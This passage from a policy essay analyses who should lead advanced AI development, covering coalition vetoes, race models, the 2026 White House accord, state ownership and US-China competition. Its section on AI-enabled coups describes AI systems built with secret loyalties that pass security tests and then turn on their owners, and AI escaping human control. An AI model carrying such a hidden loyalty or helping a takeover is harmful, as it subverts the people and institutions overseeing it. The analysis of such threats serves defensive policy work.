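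Whether vetoes make the project safer depends on what happens when members disagree. Suppose six states must all approve each new deployment, and each has an independent 90% chance of approving. The chance that all six approve is only 53%, so the coalition will be slow and cautious. But if the system keeps running unless all six agree to stop it, a single state can keep a dangerous system going. A cautious coalition would require broad agreement to start or continue, and let any member order a pause. Those rules would make it easy for a rival outside the coalition to overtake it.

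Adding members also makes leaks more likely. If each of ten members independently has a 3% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 26%. The coalition could reduce this risk by keeping the weights at one site and giving members shared control over their use instead of their own copies. The host state could then seize the site, so the host would need to be a state that the others trusted or could punish. Any member could also leave with what its engineers had learned and start a national project.

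### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give the most detailed account of how someone could use AI to take over a country. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, so a coup needs many supporters. AI that outperforms the best humans at strategy, weapons development and hacking could do these people's work, and a plotter might then need hardly anyone. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

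- Singular loyalty: a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Secret loyalty: somebody who builds the systems makes them serve a hidden master. Military robots might pass every security test and then turn on the government that bought them.
- Exclusive access: a few people have AI far better than anyone else's, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

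Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters. Davidson distinguishes three routes to power in an interview (Wiblin, 2025, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*). Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their office.

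A company's executives have the best opportunity to insert a secret loyalty into an AI system, because they control its training. But they have no army, so they would have to build one in secret or subvert somebody else's. A head of government already commands an army and can openly demand that AI systems be loyal to one person, as ordinary obedience to the chain of command. A government that also builds the AI can demand loyalty openly or insert it secretly during training.

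A coalition is less exposed to singular loyalty because no single person commands all its members' forces. It is still exposed to secret loyalty, and the damage could be worse, because if every member's army used the same system, an engineer who had tampered with it could threaten all of them at once.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers.

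Buying AI systems from several vendors protects a government against some of these dangers better than others. Suppose each vendor independently has a 5% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its systems, so a government with one vendor faces a 5% risk. With three vendors, the chance that at least two have done so is only 0.7%, but the chance that at least one has is 14%. Using three vendors therefore lowers the risk if a coup requires most of the army's systems, but raises it if one vendor's systems are enough. It gives no protection against a president whom all three vendors' systems obey.

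The safeguard against a disloyal president is a system that refuses to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. If this worked, AI soldiers might be a better check on coups than human soldiers, who sometimes join them. But somebody has to write the rule, and somebody will be able to change it. Control of the system then depends on who can retrain it and whether they can do so without others noticing.

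The analysis of AI-enabled coups describes how one could happen but doesn't establish how likely that is. Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, and it would require systems well beyond those of 2026. The risk also overlaps with loss of control in the strict sense, because plotters who replaced human soldiers with AI would have fewer people to restrain the AI if it turned out to have goals of its own.

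### One project or several

Some people want the United States, or the West, to merge its leading AI projects into one, usually under government control. The security case for merging is strongest when the top companies are only weeks apart, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in September 2026, because a thief then needs to steal from only one of them. If three companies each have an independent 20% chance of losing their best model to spies, the chance that at least one does is 49%. A merged project would be safer if its own chance of theft were below 49%, even though spies would concentrate on it. Merging would also end the race between American companies and pool their chips, which could lengthen the lead over China.

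Researchers at Forethought oppose such a merger, mostly because it would concentrate power. The leaders of a single project would have exclusive access to the best AI, and no other laboratory would have a comparable system to detect or resist a takeover. The government could also no longer buy AI from independent providers. If officials ran the project, they would be responsible for preventing a coup while also being the people best placed to stage one.

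Economic models support part of the case for merging. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the first to reach AGI gains a large prize. Each additional firm makes the others devote a larger share to speed. Even if the industry's total resources stay the same, development speeds up and catastrophe becomes more likely, given that AGI arrives.

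Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they expect to lose but race anyway because, like the players in Tan's model, they would suffer equally from a rival's catastrophe. Giving firms more resources, such as chips, always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the chance of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical number and raises it when the number is above. A government that wanted to subsidise safety would therefore do better to limit the number of firms first.

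A government-sponsored project focused on safety is an option between a merger and a private race. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, reports their finding that such a project could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. The project would add a competitor instead of removing some, so it would help only if it was cautious.

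### Why labs race in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates three reasons for a lab to hurry. The lab prefers to receive its profits sooner (discounting), it counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates (the shared hazard), and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize (the contest).

The model covers the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each level of capability, but it also means spending longer at that level. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least:

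*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. These values give 8.25% a month, of which discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, the shared hazard 0.5 and the contest 7.5. If a single rule set every lab's pace to maximise their joint payoff, the labs would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

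| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If Gan instead starts by making each lab count the whole hazard from its own research, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39%. The average over the two orders is 65%.

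Gan says these numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risks. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If that chance is 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%. Gan also assumed that labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. Gan therefore attributes to the contest any haste that discounting and the shared hazard cannot explain. If real labs hurry because each believes it is the safest, as in Tan's model, this would include that haste too.

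In the table, the effect of the number of labs also depends on the assumption that the danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, a fourth lab may not make the others race harder, although the total risk still rises in all of Gan's cases.

In this model, a single lab with no rivals would behave as if it were under the common rule, with a 6% risk. But a merged American project would still have a Chinese rival. Gan leaves out foreign competitors. If we count a Chinese project as one more equal lab, merging three American labs reduces the number of labs from four to two and the risk from 81% to 53%. That is a large reduction, but much smaller than the one from 75% to 6%.

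The model also excludes coups. Suppose the chance of a coup is 5% with three racing labs, a coup is as bad as any other catastrophe, and there is no foreign rival. A merger is then the better choice unless it raises the chance of a coup above about 75%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the threshold falls to about 26%. People who agree about coups may therefore still disagree about merging because they disagree about how dangerous a race is.

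A common rule on research can also slow a race. In Gan's model it gives the same 6% as a merger and leaves three independent labs in place, so it is better than a merger if merging adds any risk of a coup. But the rule is hard to enforce, because a lab that secretly broke it would improve its odds of winning. Inspectors might also find one project easier to watch than three.

In Gan's model, restraint by the leader alone reduces risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. If one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Rivals might even speed up in response to a small slowdown from the starting point, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab has to lose. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, by contrast, rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing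 down.

### The White House accord and creeping state influence

A company can stay in the lead while the state gains influence over it, and events in the United States in late 2026 show how. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces:

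1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or a single method of testing, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

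The audits could still catch accidents, since someone outside the company would check whether its controls work. They are less suited to catching a coup, because the four layers cover how models behave, not what executives may order them to do. An auditor looking for hacking might also miss a model's secret loyalty to the person paying for the audit.

Gan applies the model to the accord and finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. If audits led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would bring the risk to 4%.

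The state gained more influence through later measures. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In November the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. These measures put an intelligence chief in regular contact with the leading companies, though they don't let officials give orders to a model.

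A state can also gain control through ownership. Nationalisation usually means taking over a whole company, but the state can also buy part of one. In June, Trump spoke of making AI companies "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Mint reports that in July Altman discussed offering the government 5% of OpenAI, and suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund. Asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By late November he was also considering a stake in Nvidia.

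The federal government has made such investments before. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, of the companies in which the government had acquired stakes during Trump's second term. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at Cato, objects that the government should not own part of companies it regulates. In AI, the effect of this conflict of interest would depend on which labs the government owned shares in. A government that owned part of one lab would profit when that lab beat the others, so it would have a reason to regulate that lab's safety less strictly. If it owned an equal share of every American lab, it would gain nothing from one beating another. Its financial incentives would then be close to those under Gan's common rule, at least until a foreign lab joined the race.

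The government cannot outvote the other shareholders with a 5% stake, but it doesn't need to outvote them to influence a company. The government held no shares in Nvidia when the board brought back Huang, yet CBS News describes the White House's role as instrumental. Contracts, export licences and the threat of an investigation can all influence a board. Such control is harder to check than formal nationalisation, because there may be no law to challenge and no record of an order. Congress could investigate, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will do so.

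Formal nationalisation would make the government's responsibility clear, but it would not fix the company's existing problems. For example, a secret loyalty that an executive had already built into the AI system would remain after the change of owner.

### Does the survey's ranking hold up?

Kilian and colleagues' respondents rated a coalition as the safest leader, followed by a country, an individual and an institution such as a company. The coalition's first place is the easiest part of this ranking to defend, because its members can stop one another from misusing the system. That protects against a coup better than any safeguard inside a company or a single government. But it requires real vetoes, a pause that any member can order, and no close rival outside the coalition. Without these, one country could control the coalition in practice, or the coalition could move so slowly that a more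 reckless developer overtakes it.

The gap between a country and an institution, 0.39 against 0.77, is much harder to justify. The best evidence that companies are dangerous comes from models of competition, which apply just as well to governments. A government with no close rival would probably be safer than four companies with close rivals, but mostly because it would face less competition. A government looks worse than a company on concentration of power, because it already has an army and would not have the outside regulator that a company has.

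Someone who mainly fears an accident in a corporate race could therefore reasonably keep the survey's order, provided a government takeover would end the race, but someone who mainly fears a coup should reverse it.

The individual's score of 0.56 is the least convincing. The question supposes that this person is ahead of every company and state, but respondents may have thought that a lone developer could not do much damage. An individual leader would have no board, no colleagues who could refuse and no public duties, so nobody could check them unless the authorities found out in time. That should make an individual the most dangerous of the four.

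## Arguments for and against caring which country leads

Many people care less about whether a company or a government leads AI development than about which country it is in. The case for securing a lead for one's own country, or for democracies, needs four premises:

1. Whoever builds the most powerful AI first gains a lasting advantage over everyone else.
2. The winner's government will decide what to do with that advantage.
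3. That government will use it better than the rival's would.
4. The gain outweighs any risk that racing adds.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in detail in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amodei, who called for a slowdown in September 2026, made a similar case earlier. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase that Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise in *The Manhattan Trap*. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei defended American limits on chip sales to China as a way to keep democracies ahead.

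In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win the race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes both documents and distinguishes two arguments for racing, one based on national self-interest and the other on what is best for the world. A Chinese official could accept the self-interest argument with the countries swapped, so it implies that both countries should race. The moral argument can support at most one of them, since they can't both be the better leader.

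### Would the winner gain a lasting advantage?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his main example of what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 in a 100-hour ground war. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

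If progress were ten times faster than usual, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, which is roughly the Gulf War gap. But a six-month lead, about how far China was behind in 2026, would be worth only five years, and progress would have to be at least 40 times faster than usual for it to match the Gulf War gap. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI systems build better AI systems in quick succession, perhaps through hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces.

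Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more doubtful. An AI system that could overwhelm today's armies might not overwhelm a rival whose system is only slightly worse. A follower could also steal the leader's weights or sabotage its data centres. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 keeps out the best-resourced states. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics may progress too slowly for a leader to build them quickly.

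They don't claim that any of this is conclusive. AI might help laboratories defend themselves, and Aschenbrenner wants tighter security at the laboratories because he thinks China could otherwise catch up by stealing from them. A smaller advantage could also be valuable. But if the winner cannot dominate everyone else, the losers can catch up or resist together. Losing is then much less frightening, and there is less reason to race.

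Amodei argues, in a passage from his essay that ArnoldIT reproduced, that even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and its industrial base could help it take "a commanding lead". If he is right, the country that builds the best system may not gain the most from it. That supports limiting China's supply of chips more than it supports building American models faster.

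### Would the winner's government be in charge?

Aschenbrenner expects the state to become deeply involved in AI development. In a line quoted by Axios, he writes that superintelligence "will be the United States' most important national defense project". The American government has already stopped a company's release, that of Claude Fable 5, but this takes much less control than directing what the company's system does.

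Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive advantage over other countries would also be a decisive advantage over people at home, which would make a coup much easier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion, the most likely source of a decisive lead, would leave little time for caution and so make it more likely that nobody would control the AI.

A lasting advantage would also pass to later presidents, so people who favour or oppose an American lead because of the current president give too much weight to something temporary. How reliably the country's political system removes bad leaders matters more, as does whether it could still remove them once they had obedient AI.

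### Would that government use it better?

Aschenbrenner most fears a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. Robotic police and soldiers would obey one leader, and AI would watch every citizen for dissent, so neither a coup nor a revolt could succeed. He cites the Chinese Communist Party's record, including mass surveillance and the detention of a million Uyghurs. He admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly abroad. He also says he doesn't know what the right values are, and his argument doesn't depend on Americans having better ones. He trusts democracy because it allows people to experiment and correct mistakes.

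This is a better argument than an appeal to American virtue, but it works only if elections, courts and a free press still constrain the government after it has superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman doubt that they would, because a racing state would build the system quickly, in secret and without public input, and a small group would end up controlling it. They conclude that an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

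Amodei shares some of this concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for such power. According to The Decoder, his central demand there is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The magazine Current Affairs rejects his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, citing recent American aggression abroad.

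However, the premise is only that an American government would use AI better than a Chinese one, which could be true even if the American government used it badly. A country with contested elections and independent courts starts with more checks on its government than a one-party state, so it could lose some and still have more left. This reply is fairly convincing about repression at home but weaker about the treatment of foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections.

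The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's government issued in 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI whatever their social system, and it opposes exclusive groups drawn along ideological lines. But the State Council's 2017 development plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A state that is behind also has an obvious reason to praise equality, so the initiative is weak evidence of what China would do with a decisive advantage.

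### How much risk is a lead worth?

Suppose country A and country B could each lead. This is an invented example. If humans keep control of AI, the outcome is worth 1 if A leads and *v* if B leads, while loss of control is worth 0. Without a race, A has a 60% chance of leading and the risk of losing control is 10%. Racing raises A's chance to 80% but adds to the risk. In either case:

expected value = (chance of keeping control) × (chance that A leads + *v* × chance that B leads)

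If *v* is 0.5, the expected value without racing is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.72. Racing raises the factor in parentheses to 0.9, so A benefits only if the chance of keeping control stays above 0.8, meaning that racing adds less than 10 percentage points of risk. If *v* is 0.8, the limit is 3.75 points.

The limits are much lower if B responds by racing too. The last column gives the limits if A's chance of leading then rises only to 65%.

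| Value of a B lead (*v*) | Limit on added risk if A's chance rises to 80% | Limit if it rises to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as loss of control) | 22.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.8 | 3.75 points | 1.0 point |
| 1 (as good as an A lead) | 0 | 0 |

Whether racing seems worthwhile can depend entirely on *v*. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes that developing superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China develops it. A government that thought Chinese dominance as bad as extinction would go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. If it thought Chinese dominance only half as bad, and ignored the risk that China would lose control, the two options would be equally bad.

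Some people have put *v* below zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might adopt the reasoning of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". With *v* at −1 and A's chance rising to 80%, the limit on added risk is 60 points. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

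An official who cares mainly about national independence will probably choose a low *v*. Someone who cares equally about everyone, including future generations, has reason to choose a higher one, because people living under a foreign power can still have good lives and may one day be free. But if AI could make a dictatorship permanent, this person should choose a lower *v* too.

The example also assumes that A and B are equally likely to lose control. If B's risk without a race were 20% and A's were 10%, and racing added the same amount to both, the limits in the middle column would rise from 10 to 11.1 points when *v* is 0.5, and from 3.75 to 5.4 points when *v* is 0.8. Evidence about how careful American and Chinese developers are therefore matters most to people who care little who rules.

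### Could racing make AI safer?

Aschenbrenner thinks that trying to win could reduce the risk. The United States would have no margin for safety with a two-month lead, but with a two-year lead it could give up some of that time for safety, for example by delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, because a country that was months behind might never catch up. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win.

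In most of the race models, a longer lead allows more precautions if the leader chooses to use it. But racing also shortens the time available to everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the speed of development, which halves the time researchers have to study each generation of systems. Suppose the last stage before superintelligence would take 24 months without a race and 12 months with one. If racing gained the leader six months and it spent them all on safety, it would have only 18 months, six fewer than if nobody had raced. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest if the rival will race whatever the leader does.

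Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping. Rendall and colleagues question whether the US government would use its lead to improve safety, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. The voluntary White House accord is weak evidence to the contrary.

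### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that these assumptions make racing irrational. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the system is ready. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the people commanding it could overthrow their own government.

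In their account, spying doesn't offer a way out. If foreign spies can steal the research, rivals will keep up, and if they can't, rivals may attack. The leader could avoid this dilemma in three ways, none of which Katzke and Futerman find promising:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing to build it.
- It might hide the project, but the project's demand for electricity and chips would probably give it away.
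- Its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

So a more decisive advantage is both more desirable and more dangerous to pursue. Supporters of racing who assume in the first premise that the prize is enormous cannot treat the risks in the fourth as ordinary.

The threat of war is the least certain part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues count it as one of three dangers of a race, along with being overtaken and losing control of AI. But they note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

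Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because they assume mutual restraint is five times as good as racing alone, which someone who sees a real chance of lasting American supremacy would reject.

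Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use less extreme numbers. Mutual restraint and racing alone are both worth 3, a mutual race is worth 1, and holding back while the rival races is worth 0. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only in the sense that racing isn't better in every case. Racing and restraint are worth the same if the rival holds back, but racing is better if the rival races, so a state should still race if it sees any chance that its rival will. Their case therefore needs further benefits from cooperation. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state should hold back once it thought its rival at least 50% likely to do so.

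Their case also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race, which the payoffs leave out. In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about China. They noted that the United States had at times loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it were racing, and they traced most talk of a race to Americans, often in the technology industry. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark likewise argues that trying to win would harm American security.

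However, Rendall and colleagues rely mainly on Western authors for China's intentions, and public statements would not reveal a secret programme. Some Chinese companies aim for superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which noted that Alibaba's chief executive plans to pursue it with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is not a national project, but Aschenbrenner expects the Party to launch one as AI becomes more profitable and capable. If he is right, American restraint would not prevent a Chinese effort, though on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view, an American crash programme meant to beat China could provoke one.

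### Whom the public trusts

In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Experts in the 2022 survey similarly rated a Western lead much less harmful than an Asia-Pacific one. But Pew did not survey people in China, and nine of the 25 countries belong to the EU.

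Trust in a regulator is also different from the safety of the developers it regulates. The EU was the most trusted of the three, yet Mistral, the only European company in the AI Safety Index, came last. Most people can't inspect how a laboratory tests its models, so their answers probably depend more on their general opinion of a government. An alliance, a trade dispute or an unpopular president could change those answers even if nothing changed in the laboratories.

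Trust may still affect safety by lowering rivals' enmity, but that depends much more on the trust of the close follower's government than on that of the public in 25 countries.

Racing also has little public support in the leading country. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until then, ran the poll, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding.

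### Countries that will not lead

Most countries have no realistic chance of building transformative AI first, yet a loss of control would harm them as much as it would harm the leader. If a country would do equally well under A and B, its *v* is 1, and it gains nothing in return for any risk that racing adds. Even a country that mildly prefers A, with *v* at 0.8, should oppose a race that adds 5 points of risk, though A's government, with *v* at 0.5, would think the same race worthwhile. A leader that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to accept more risk than most of the world would want.

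Some outsiders have a clear preference about which country leads. Taiwan has strong reasons to fear a Chinese lead, so its *v* might be close to zero, but a race could also start a war on its territory. America's allies in Asia may prefer an American lead for their own defence, while Russia or Iran might prefer a Chinese one.

For many smaller countries, the size of the lead may matter more than who has it. If two powers stay roughly level, a smaller country can bargain with both for access to AI, and the two can restrain each other. If one gains a decisive advantage, everyone else depends on its goodwill. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal would promise America's adversaries non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, but nobody could force a dominant America to keep its word. A small country could therefore prefer an American lead to a Chinese one and still want either lead to be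 small.

Countries that aren't leading can also add to the danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects probably can't compete with the leading companies now, but cheaper computing power and stolen weights could change that. Victory by one superpower would then protect the world only if that superpower could also stop everyone else from building a dangerous system.

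Such countries can also reduce the risk without catching up. No state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so a state that found a better way to align AI would have reason to share it. Rendall and colleagues compare such sharing with the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country with few chips could contribute, as long as the leaders adopted its methods and didn't treat a partial solution as a reason to go faster.

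## How leadership affects international agreements

States could agree to limit an AI race, but the state that is ahead would give up more by stopping, and a state that is behind may suspect the leader of trying to make its advantage permanent. The size of the lead affects which terms each will accept, and the leader's location affects which countries' companies the agreement has to bind and where inspectors have to go.

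### What each side will accept

An agreement to pause AI development can preserve the leader's advantage or eliminate it, depending on its terms. In September 2026 the best American model scored 167 on Epoch AI's index and the best Chinese model about 157. If both countries froze the training of new models, the United States would keep a lead worth just over eight months of progress. If they agreed to a ceiling of 170 instead, American developers would reach it in under three months and Chinese developers in about 11, ending the lead. The leader should therefore prefer a freeze and the follower a ceiling, even if both worry equally about safety.

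A hypothetical example shows how one state's lead affects which agreements would benefit both sides. Suppose finishing first is worth 1 to a state, finishing second is worth 0.2 and a catastrophe is worth 0. A race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and the leader has an 80% chance of finishing first if there is no catastrophe. An agreement would cut the risk to 5%, but could also change each state's chance of finishing first. The leader would gain from any agreement that gave it at least a 63% chance, and the follower would gain from any that gave the leader at most an 87% chance. If the two states were equally likely to win the race, both would gain from an agreement that gave each of them between a 38% and a 62% chance.

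A large lead still allows an agreement, but only an unequal one. Doubt about the danger narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. If the race carried a risk of only 10%, the leader would insist on at least a 74% chance, and the follower would concede at most 82%.

Disagreement about who is winning can eliminate the range of deals both sides would accept. If the follower in the first case believed it had a 50% chance of winning, it would reject any deal that gave the leader more than 62%, while the leader would still want at least 63%. Something similar may be true of the United States and China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says that America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

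Closely matched states also have the most to gain from cheating. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' contest formula, with decisiveness at 10, a secret gain of 0.1 raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 73% if it is level with its rival. If one state leads by 0.4, the same gain would raise the leader's chance from 98% to 99%, or the follower's from 2% to 5%. Closely matched states could agree on fair terms most easily, but they would therefore need the best inspections.

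### Verifying chips, training runs and unreleased models

Inspectors would probably start with chips, because few factories make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But a country's developers can also use chips abroad. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which had expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. Inspectors who visited only declared sites in China could then miss close to 40% of it. Owners of foreign data centres could report what they rent out, but the smuggled chips would still go unreported.

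At declared sites, inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on, and that developers keep records of their training runs. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and check the saved weights against the records. If 1% of the chips were working on a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Sampling can't find chips missing from the register, so Shavit's scheme also depends on tracking who owns them.

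A fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models as training methods improve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5 with far less computing power, so by the time it was released, a limit set at the amount used for GPT-5 would have allowed a much better model. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would reopen the argument about who benefits.

International agreements could limit capability directly, but inspectors would then have to test models that developers haven't released. The leader has more to lose from such access, since anything an inspector learns about its methods could help the follower. An evaluator who reported only whether a model had passed an agreed test would reveal less, but would still need some way to know that the developer had handed over its best model. A ban on releasing models is much easier to check, because releases are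 public, but it would leave a leader free to use its best system for research.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international control. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He drew on the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American government study from that March, which argued that inspection alone could not stop countries from diverting material from peaceful plants into bombs. The plan therefore called for an international authority to own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mining. Baruch added punishments for violators, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishments.

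The concessions would come in this order:

1. States would agree on the system of control and its punishments.
2. The authority would take over raw materials and then plants, in stages.
3. The United States would share its knowledge as each stage required it.
4. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its knowledge.

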